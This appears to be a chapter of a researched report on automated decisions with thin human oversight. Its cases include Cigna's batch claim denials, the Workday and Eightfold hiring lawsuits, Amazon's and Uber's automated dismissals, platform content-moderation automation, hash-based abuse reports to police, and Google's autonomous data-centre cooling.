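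Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the company's internal records. That is about 100 hours for all the doctors together, or two and a half working weeks for one person. A former Cigna doctor described a faster pace of 50 denials in 10 seconds.

| Time per claim | Where the figure comes from | Total for 300,000 claims |
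|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | A former doctor's account of 50 denials in 10 seconds | About 17 hours |
| 1.2 seconds | The average in Cigna's records | 100 hours |
| 4 minutes | An analyst checking a false alarm at Ines's bank | 20,000 hours |

The two reported speeds differ by a factor of six, perhaps because the doctor was describing only the clicking. Neither leaves time to read anything. The average could include a few careful reviews, but not many. If doctors spent five minutes on some claims and no time on the rest, 100 hours would be enough for only 1,200 careful reviews, or 0.4% of the claims.

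A few doctors also did much of the work. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared. One of them, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Over two months, one colleague rejected more than 80,000 and another more than 63,000. If all these figures cover the same period, the three doctors signed at least 264,000 of the denials.

These numbers come from company documents that the reporters saw, and former Cigna doctors confirmed that the numbers represented denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

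One of Dopke's denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who had pain in his bones. His physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had at least looked at the records, so individual review did not guarantee a sensible decision either.

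As well as speeding up reviews, PxDx led Cigna to deny claims it would otherwise have paid without review. Former executives said that a conventional denial, which involved a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it made more sense to pay cheaper claims. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than a conventional review would have cost. Cigna added the test, which made refusing these claims largely automatic.

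Muney said the list was meant to catch care that Cigna considered unnecessary or even harmful, and that everyone gains when such costs fall. Insurers have to refuse some claims, and a published list applied consistently could be fairer than a tired doctor's judgment. But patients did not know about the list, and the doctor's signature on the letter suggested that someone had considered their case.

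Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal their denials. On 300,000 denials, that would mean 15,000 appeals and 285,000 denials that nobody examined. In a letter to Cigna reported by ProPublica, the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers said that about 80% of appealed refusals to authorise treatment in advance were overturned. That figure cannot be applied to PxDx denials as a whole, because it covers a different kind of denial and people who appeal tend to have stronger cases. But it suggests that the low number of appeals is poor evidence that the denials were right.

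Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system was created to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment, so they deny payment rather than care. Faster payment is a plausible benefit for claims that match the list, but it does not explain how a doctor examines a mismatched claim in 1.2 seconds.

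Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd later ruled partly in Cigna's favour, accepting that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to sue over PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients face much the same difficulty as SCHUFA's rejected applicants, because a patient cannot tell from a letter with a doctor's signature which process produced it.

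Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Two named plaintiffs and a proposed class of other patients remained, and their claims over the batch denials were still undecided.

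## Filters and automatic triggers in hiring and firing

In hiring, software removes or ranks down applicants before anyone looks at them, so recruiters decide only among those who remain. An applicant ranked 600th may get a form email or no answer, and the recruiter may never see her name, whereas a patient whose claim Cigna refuses gets a letter about a test she remembers having. In firing, the personnel system or platform issues a warning or closes the account when a measurement of someone's work crosses a limit.

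### A thousand applicants and fifty files

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for ten customer service jobs. Its software grades them all, and a recruiter called Dana opens the top 50. She knows the work, spends fifteen minutes on each file, can reject any applicant, and makes no mistakes. She finds 30 people who could do the job well and 20 who could not.

Dana has every reason to be pleased with the software, but she doesn't know how many suitable people it left out. Here are two possibilities:

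| Suitable applicants in total | Among the 50 Dana reads | Among the other 950 | Share of suitable applicants she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The 50 files on her desk are the same in both cases, so she could not tell which case she was in even if she spent an hour on each file instead of fifteen minutes. Her review meets the working test for every file she opens, but it does not protect people whose files she never sees.

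To find out, someone has to read a random sample of the 950. A sample of 100 would contain about one suitable person in the first case and about seven in the second. At four minutes a file, reading it would take less than seven hours. The estimate would be rough, because seven suitable people in the sample would mean that the software had missed between about 30 and 130. But even at the low figure, the employer would be losing as many good applicants as it was finding.

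The sample of applications works best if the reader cannot see the grades, because a reader who knows that the software gave someone a D may simply agree with it. In experiments, recruiters have followed biased recommendations. The employer should also draw the sample before sending any rejections, so that it can interview the suitable people it finds and read further down the list if there are many.

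Sampling can also help detect discrimination, though it takes more files. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 applicants are over forty, but only 8 of the top 50 are. The software has put forward 2% of the older applicants and 7% of the younger ones. The employer can calculate this gap from the applicants' ages, but the gap alone does not show that the software passed over suitable older people. If 12% of the rejected older applicants were suitable and only 4% of the rejected younger ones, the software would probably be applying a higher standard to older people. At those rates, a sample of 100 rejected applicants would contain about five suitable older applicants and two suitable younger ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The employer would need to review several hundred files, perhaps from several vacancies.

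### How a grade reaches the applicant database

Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its personnel software. One of its products, HiredScore, grades applicants by comparing their résumés with the job description. According to Workday's *Reference* page on HiredScore settings, Workday's recruiting system sends applications and vacancies to HiredScore, which sends back the grades. The employer can switch grading on or off.

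The grades run from A, for people who meet or exceed the basic requirements, to D, for those who do not meet them. Recruiters can sort or filter the list by grade. In its *Concept* page on the grades, Workday recommends them as the most efficient way to screen, but warns that someone with a C or D might still be a great fit. In its example, an employer asks for an engineer with a master's degree and ten years' experience, but the recruiter prefers a grade C applicant with a bachelor's degree and eight years of more relevant work.

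That is sensible advice, but the recruiter in the example reaches the C applicant only after reviewing the As and Bs. If one job had 200 As and Bs, she would probably stop before reaching the Cs. HiredScore also gives no grade to anyone whose résumé is missing or in an unsupported file format. A recruiter who filters for A and B would presumably not see these people either, however well qualified.

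According to Workday's *Reference* page on candidate actions, a recruiter can select any number of candidates and change their status together, and HiredScore then updates the employer's applicant database. HiredScore therefore has write access to that database, although a person still starts the update. A recruiter could filter for grade D, select everyone and reject them all without reading a résumé.

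Workday's recruiting system can also reject applicants automatically. *Steps*, a Workday guide for administrators, explains how to set rules that advance or decline applicants, for example by declining anyone who is not eligible to work in the country. The rules can use the application, job details, questionnaire answers and assessment results. The guide does not list HiredScore grades among these inputs, but Workday's *Reference* page on HiredScore's features includes a "Candidate Fast Lane", which automatically advances top-rated applicants to the hiring manager.

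If the manager fills the job from the first ten people to arrive, everyone outside the Fast Lane misses out without any record of a rejection, even though the Fast Lane itself rejects no one. Other vendors automate the rejection openly. Baker's help page for the Access Group's recruitment software describes a feature that scores applicants' answers and can automatically reject applicants who don't meet set criteria.

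### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with a finance degree, who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and that every application failed. One was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract role he already held there. He applied to another company, Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

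Workday's main defence is that it supplies software and its customers decide whom to reject. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered this defence in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

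US anti-discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers give it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether it uses software or people to do that job. She rejected Mobley's alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find applicants for employers, and she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. She allowed the claim of disparate impact, which alleges that the tools put certain groups at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

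At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without employers knowing. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable. The EU judges in the SCHUFA case worried about much the same gap.

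Workday's tools allegedly take part in choosing applicants, by recommending some and rejecting others. Lin did not make every software company responsible for its customers' hiring. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing.

Lin thought the rejections in the middle of the night made it plausible that software had decided. The 1:50 a.m. email is good evidence that nobody read the application, since a recruiter at Unum is unlikely to have been reading résumés at that hour. But it is weak evidence that an AI model rejected the application, because an employer's own rule about work permits or qualifications could produce a rejection just as quickly. In that case, Workday would be in the position of the spreadsheet maker.

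### Who has been "denied" a recommendation

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally on behalf of a nationwide group (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The group covers people aged forty or over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations".

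Workday objected that the group had no members, because its software does not recommend applicants or screen them out. Lin pointed to another of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She reasoned that the software could take part in the decision even if it could not reject anyone by itself. An applicant marked "low" might count as having been denied a recommendation.

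Under her definition, a person belongs to the group if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the person automatically. She left the two sides to work out which labels count as recommendations. The answer could depend on how recruiters use the labels, because if a recruiter opens only the "strong" files, applications marked "good" go unread along with those marked "low".

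Lin also held that, for an order to stop the practice, people in the group need only show that they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply through Workday again. They need not show that they would have got the job. An applicant can hardly prove that if a filter rejected her before anyone looked at her application. Claims for money may require more.

Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the size of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. Her order meant only that they would be notified and could join.

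### The rulings and filings of 2026

On 6 March 2026, Lin confirmed that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive (2026) reported. Workday told the outlet that its products focus on human decision-making and that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. A model not trained to use age can still disadvantage older people through details that correlate with it, such as graduation year. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the ruling before the rest of the case was finished, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

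On 22 June the judge allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday is responsible for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are also liable. Workday has its headquarters in California, where it allegedly designs and runs the tools.

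On 1 June, the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data from Workday's bias tests of its software, so the applicants suing the company will not see them, Law360 reported. Companies might test less if opponents could always obtain the results. But the ruling leaves the applicants without what may be the most direct evidence on whether the tools treat older people worse.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want for race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. The plaintiffs' statements describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed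 features and from nearly 500 that had not.

This weakens the inference from Mobley's long run of rejections. If most of those employers had the features switched off, something other than Workday's AI must explain many of the rejections. But the software could still have disadvantaged older applicants. Suppose a filter cut their chance of an interview from 5% to 2%. Of every 100 applications from older people, 98 would fail instead of 95, so almost all would have the same result with or without the filter. Detecting the difference would require records of scores, ages and outcomes for many applicants, and Workday says the data obtained so far contain no ages.

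Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. She has not found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### Eightfold and the right to see a report

Another suit concerns what applicants can find out. In January 2026, job seekers sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). They allege that Eightfold gathers data on people from social media and other online sources and scores applicants from zero to five. They also allege that low-ranked candidates were discarded before any person saw their applications (National Law Review, *AI Hiring Under Fire*, 2026). Eightfold disputes the claims (Kulp, 2026).

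The plaintiffs argue that the scores are consumer reports, like the credit reports that lenders buy, and that applicants should therefore get the disclosures and the chance to correct errors that US law requires for such reports. They do not argue that the scores are biased. The case was in federal court by April, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

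If they win, applicants could correct errors such as a wrong job title or a profile mixed up with a stranger's. That would help some of the 950 people Dana never sees, but not those the model scores too low despite accurate data.

### Warnings and dismissals at Amazon

Errors are easier to find in firing than in hiring, because a dismissed worker knows she has been dismissed and can usually say what the system got wrong. But it is hard to get someone to listen before the dismissal takes effect.

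In April 2019, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge on a letter from a lawyer for Amazon in a labour dispute over a Baltimore warehouse. According to the letter, Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon said it had dismissed about 300 full-time workers there for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. The site had about 2,500 full-time staff when the article appeared.

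Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process, denied that an automatic system dismisses employees, and said that it coached and retrained people who fell behind. Both accounts can be true if software writes the notice and a manager delivers it. There is a human checkpoint if the notice is held until a manager investigates and signs it. If the dismissal goes ahead unless a manager steps in, the override works only when the manager notices a doubtful case and has the time and confidence to object.

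One of the measures was "time off task", the time a worker spent not scanning items. A broken scanner and an unauthorised break can leave the same 25-minute gap in the data, and only someone who asks the worker can tell which it was. In June 2021, Amazon said it would average time off task over a longer period. This makes a single bad day less likely to trigger a warning, but the average still doesn't show why a worker stopped scanning.

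Amazon's Flex drivers deliver parcels in their own cars as independent contractors and have no warehouse supervisor to appeal to. *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021), by Spencer Soper of Bloomberg, describes software that rated them on measures such as punctuality and completed deliveries, and emails that ended their contracts with little sign of human involvement. One driver, Stephen Normandin, said Amazon had penalised him for problems outside his control, such as locked apartment complexes. Former managers told Soper that Amazon knew the system would make mistakes but found it cheaper to trust the software than to pay people to investigate. Amazon called the drivers' accounts anecdotal and unrepresentative and said it investigated every appeal, but drivers make these appeals after they have lost the work.

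AI may also influence who loses their job in a mass layoff. Starr's *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of AI Bias Claims* discusses a California suit alleging that Meta's use of AI in recent layoffs harmed employees on protected leave. A productivity measure that counted a month of leave as a month without output would put those employees at a disadvantage, but the allegation remains untested.

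### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Unlike Amazon in the Flex reports, Uber described its human review in detail. Drivers from the UK and Portugal lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud, and they sued in the Netherlands, where the company has its European base. They relied on the EU rule on decisions based solely on automated processing, which also governed the SCHUFA case.

Uber said that its software only detected signs of possible fraud. It said that staff in a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. A district court accepted this in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated the closures as automated decisions because it found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic.

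The number of reviewers did not satisfy the court, because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers look at the same fraud signals. Suppose the software flags a driver for an odd route that he took because the police had closed a road. Two conscientious employees can agree that the route looks suspicious, and they won't learn about the closure unless they ask him.

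Uber had to show what its staff actually did, and describing the procedure was not enough. A review without a conversation might still have satisfied a court if Uber had shown it thorough case notes from trained investigators.

In a separate judgment on the same day, the court dealt with Ola, another ride-hailing company, which gave drivers fraud probability scores and earnings profiles and used them when allocating rides. The court held that this too was automated decision-making with a significant effect on drivers, and ordered Ola to explain it. There was no closed account to review, because a driver with a bad score could stay on the platform and earn less. Like the applicants whom Dana never sees, he had no way of knowing what work he had missed.

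## Content moderation: from sorting the queue to removing posts and reporting users

A social media platform can close an account, as Uber did, but it often does so after a series of smaller decisions about individual posts. Software makes many of those decisions and can also generate reports that reach the police.

### From a score to a suspended account

When someone uploads a post, a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) scores how likely the post is to break a rule, such as a ban on nudity. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 99 and the platform has set two thresholds. A post that scores from 60 to 94 joins a queue for a human moderator and stays visible while it waits. The platform immediately removes any post that scores 95 or more.

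Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, points out that software has made two decisions before a moderator sees anything: which posts are suspect, and which of those to remove immediately. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has added a third decision by using language models to take posts out of the queue when the models are confident that the posts are harmless, according to TechRound.

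A platform can turn more of the classifier's recommendations into automatic removals by lowering the second threshold, without changing the model. In this invented example, the classifier flags 10,000 posts a day, 5,860 of which break the rules, and moderators wrongly remove 5% of the harmless posts they review.

| Removal threshold | Automatic removals | Posts sent to moderators | Harmless posts the software removes | Harmless posts moderators remove | Total wrongful removals |
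|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 40 | 205 | 245 |
| 90 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 140 | 200 | 340 |
| 80 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 640 | 175 | 815 |

Lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 saves moderators 25 hours a day if they spend 30 seconds on each post. Wrongful removals more than triple, because the extra posts have lower scores and a larger share of them are harmless. But the number of rule-breaking posts that stay visible while they wait for a moderator falls from 3,900 to 1,500. A platform could reasonably choose 80 for videos of violence and 95 for nudity.

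A removal often adds a penalty, or "strike", to the user's account, and enough strikes suspend it. If software also counts the strikes, a few wrongful removals can suspend an account without anyone reviewing it. These mistakes tend to affect the same users repeatedly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from a body that settles disputes between users and platforms, describes a Czech photographer of artistic nudes whose picture Facebook removed even though he had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. It is unclear whether software or a person made that mistake, but a classifier that misjudged one such picture would probably misjudge the next.

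### How platforms came to rely on automatic removal

When the pandemic began in March 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent moderators home and gave software more of the work. YouTube chose to remove too much rather than too little. By its own figures, it took down about 11.4 million videos from April to June, compared with about 6.1 million in the previous quarter. Appeals roughly doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from about a quarter to about half. Appeals at Facebook fell because it lacked the staff to offer them in every case, so the drop doesn't show that it made fewer mistakes. Facebook also removed less material about suicide and self-harm, because that work depended heavily on people.

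YouTube brought moderators back later that year, but the longer-term trend was towards automation. In spring 2022, software made about 48 million of TikTok's 113 million removals, or 42%, as Mia Sato reported in The Verge. In the last quarter of 2025, it made 152.6 million of 175.3 million, or 87%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

Meta, by contrast, announced in January 2025 that it would reduce automatic enforcement. It would stop scanning automatically for less serious violations and wait for users to report them, while software would keep looking for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. It would also require more confidence before removing a post.

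Meta's enforcement mistakes fell by more than 90%, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. The resulting harm seems to have been small at first. TechRound reported that bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of what people viewed on Facebook.

Meta also announced that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts. That figure is accurate, but it makes the error rate look low because most posts are harmless and in no danger of removal. Roughly one in ten of the posts Meta removed was taken down by mistake. Particle.news puts the total at about 52.7 million wrongful removals on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter, or more than half a million a day. A small software fault can quickly add to that number. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the company's false positives for a very brief period in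 late 2025.

Meta has since begun replacing the moderators who review the queue. In March 2026 it said it would rely less on the outside firms that employ many of them, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). Large language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise the share to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. When a model reviews the queue instead of a person, the human check is lost even if the thresholds stay the same.

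Meta says that in its tests these models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and that some of the remaining teams have half their former staff. Meta rejects the claim that its moderation is dysfunctional. Both accounts could be partly right, because an average over all posts would hardly change if the models did badly in a small language. The models learned from moderators' past decisions in appeals, so if few moderators remain, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train and test them on.

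TikTok has cut its moderators for the EU from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). TikTok removed about 104 million uploads there in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

### Automated decisions by platform

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. Platforms also send a version without personal data to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026, the database showed that 367 platforms, including some that deal with unsafe or prohibited products, had filed 3.8 billion statements in 180 days. The platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

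Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with the reports that the eight largest social networks published about the second half of 2025. The two often disagree:

| Platform | Decisions in the EU database | The platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | A similar share |
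| Pinterest | 99% partly automated | Very high levels of full automation |
| Facebook and Instagram | None fully automated | Extensive automation |
| X | Almost none automated | 20.9 million actions on X's own initiative that are missing from the database |

X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, but it made them on the same day that users created the posts, and the researchers consider this combination implausible. The database therefore cannot be used to tell which platform automates most. TikTok may stand out partly because it fills in the form more accurately than the others.

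In the same reports, TikTok said that 97.6% of the posts its software acted on broke the rules. If the same rate held for the roughly 98 million uploads it removed automatically in the first half of 2026, about 2.3 million of those removals were mistakes.

Even an accurate label would not tell a user what went wrong. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) applies ten questions to the database's format, one of which is whether an outsider could reconstruct the decision from the record. Nothing in the format would make this possible. The database was built for transparency at scale, so this isn't a defect, but a user needs more than the word "automated" to contest a removal.

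### Reports that nobody has opened

US law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police.

In June 2015, Google's software automatically reported a user called Luke Wilson to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Google employees had earlier looked at certain images and classified them as child abuse. For each one, the software stored a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file, and compared it with the hashes of files that users uploaded. Four images attached to Wilson's emails matched. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments. The first person to look at them was an agent in San Diego, who had no warrant. He used what he saw to get warrants for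 Wilson's email account and home, where officers found thousands more images. A court sentenced Wilson to 11 years in prison.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already looked at a file, the police can generally look at the same file without a warrant. The government argued that Google had already looked at Wilson's files, but a federal appeals court disagreed in *United States v. Wilson*, in an opinion by Judge Berzon (2021). Google's report told the agent that the files matched known images, but he learned what they showed by opening them, and he used that information to get the warrants. A Google employee had at most seen someone else's copy, which did not reduce Wilson's own right to privacy. The government had also failed to prove that the copies were identical. The court vacated the conviction.

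The ruling differed from earlier decisions by other courts, according to EPIC (2021), a privacy group that filed a brief in the case. A California court had approved the same search of Wilson's files a year earlier. In 2024, a second federal appeals court agreed in *United States v. Maher* that a hash match did not justify opening a file without a warrant, but it allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

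The San Diego task force now gets a warrant before it opens a file that the company has not viewed. A judge therefore considers the case before an officer opens the file, but the ruling does not require anyone at Google to check a match. If a Google employee had opened Wilson's attachments, the agent might not have needed a warrant, so human review at the company can mean that no judge considers the case before the officer looks.

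A hash match starts with an image that a person has examined, while a classifier that looks for new images or suspicious conversations has no such image to compare against. Its mistaken reports may reach an officer before anyone notices the error. Meta says Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports to NCMEC in the last quarter of 2025, or about 28,000 a day. More than 660,000 of them concerned inappropriate interactions with children, which are harder to judge without context than copies of a known image.

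Investigators have complained that Meta's automated tools flood them with "junk", according to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* (2026). An agent in New Mexico testified that reports from Meta to his department doubled from 2024 to 2025 and that many lacked crucial images, videos or text. Officers cannot check a report without the material that was flagged.

*Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that a Meta executive blamed the federal reporting law. The defence has some force, because a company that knowingly fails to report can be fined, while a useless report does it little harm. But it does not explain why so many reports lacked the material an officer would need. According to Briefly's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*, Meta has said that people will keep "a key role" in reports to law enforcement. That leaves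 open whether anyone reads each report.

### The case for automatic removal

TikTok removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of its uploads, which implies some 35 billion uploads in total. No workforce could watch them all, so software has to search for the ones that may break the rules.

Moderators could approve each removal instead of leaving it to software. If each video took 30 seconds to review, about 2,900 full-time moderators could have checked all 175 million before TikTok took them down, and TikTok employs 3,738 for the EU alone. The number needed would actually be considerably higher, since many videos are longer and moderators would also have to watch the flagged videos that turn out to be harmless. Clyde argues that human review cannot keep up with automated decisions, but for removals the obstacles are cost and delay.

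Delay is the better argument for automation. A video of an attack can spread widely while it waits in a queue, and a moderator who removes it the next morning has prevented little. TikTok took down 96.3% of the content it removed before any user reported it, according to Social Media Today. (Other users may still have seen it.)

Automation also reduces how much violent and extreme material moderators have to view. Clyde describes them spending their days looking at such material under pressure to work faster. Meta says its new systems suit the "repetitive reviews of graphic content", according to TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*. This is hard to dispute for exact copies, because once an employee has classified an image of abuse, software can find copies without making more people look at them. The argument is weaker for a borderline joke or a photograph of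 a nude, which software is more likely to misjudge and which does a moderator little harm.

### When the check comes after the removal

The DSA lets a platform remove a post automatically, but if the user complains, Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Supervision is a loose enough requirement that a model could draft the answers and an employee could approve them in batches, as Cigna's doctors did with claim denials.

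It is doubtful that platforms meet even that standard. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that Meta was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only through more AI. In October 2025 the European Commission had preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively, partly because users could not submit explanations or evidence with an appeal (EU Reporter, 2025, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). That restriction removes the main advantage of a later check, which is that the user can supply context the first decision lacked.

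Complaints correct many mistakes. In the DSA's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions within the platforms' own systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). But if platforms had made decisions throughout those years at the rate the database recorded in 2026, users would have contested only about 1% of all decisions.

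When the invented platform lowers its removal threshold from 95 to 80, it automatically removes another 3,000 posts a day, 600 of them harmless. If moderators checked all 3,000 before removal, they would wrongly remove 30 of the harmless ones. If the platform instead removed all the posts first and moderators reviewed only those whose users complained, the 2,400 rule-breaking posts would come down immediately. With a quarter of users complaining, moderators would have only 750 posts to review, but about 460 harmless posts would stay down, roughly fifteen times as many as with checks before removal. Reviewing complaints would restore all but 30 of the harmless posts only if all 600 users who posted them complained, and the posts would still be missing until moderators restored them.

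Users who lose a complaint can go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. In the year to March 2026, it took an average of 65 days to decide a case. When it could examine a removed post, it disagreed with the platform 52% of the time. This suggests that the platforms' own complaint systems miss many mistakes, although, as with Cigna's appeals, it is not the error rate for all cases.

In 72% of its decisions, the Appeals Centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Appeals over suspended accounts fared worst. The Centre received more than 14,000 of them, and over 5,000 were within its remit, but it got the material it needed to decide fewer than 150. It ruled for the user in 35% of those. Platforms do not have to follow any of the Centre's decisions, so a user who wins by default may still not get their account back.

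The value of a late correction depends on what the user has lost. The Czech photographer complained in December 2025 and got the picture back in March 2026. That delay may be tolerable for a portfolio, but it makes a post about a January election useless. Someone who sells through an Instagram account can lose three months' income. If the platform has sent a report to the police, restoring the account does not withdraw the report.

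## Infrastructure: from operator advice to automatic control

Google took people out of the control of its data-centre cooling in one publicly announced step, whereas platforms took them out of content moderation gradually, and the platforms' own reports disagree about how far they have gone. Google's engineers also designed safeguards to replace the operator who used to approve each action.

### Google's cooling software as an adviser

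Servers turn electricity into heat, and pumps, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines) carry the heat away. Fixed rules control most of this equipment, and engineers make adjustments. Jim Gao, the engineer who led Google's project, illustrates the difficulty by pointing out that ten machines, each with ten possible settings, allow ten billion combinations, of which people only ever try a tiny fraction.

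In 2016, Google and its AI lab DeepMind tested software that recommended settings at a couple of data centres. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao recalls looking at the recommendations with plant operators in Iowa and thinking they had to be wrong. They tried the settings anyway, and energy use fell. Google (2016) announced a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. Computer Weekly's *Google Deepmind doubles down on AI-led efforts to improve datacentre energy efficiency* reports that the figure came from one live data centre. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics later faulted the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

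Operators reviewed each recommendation and entered the settings by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators complained this took too much effort and supervision. Gao says the operators grew tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work, and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Joe Kava, who led Google's data centres, decided to automate the work.

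Bank of America dropped its detailed fraud reviews for largely the same reason, but Google put much more in place of the human check.

### The five-minute cycle and its eight safeguards

By August 2018, the software was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. Gao remembers an early test in which a colleague submitted a code change from a laptop and a chiller the size of a bus started up beside them.

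Every five minutes, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use. The software then chooses the settings that should use the least energy within safety constraints and sends them from the cloud to the data centre. The local control system checks the settings and applies them without a person approving each one.

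Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Suppose the model proposes slowing a pump, which would save power but let some servers overheat.

Uncertainty estimation might stop the proposal first. The software calculates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. This helps in unfamiliar situations, but not when the model has high confidence in a wrong action.

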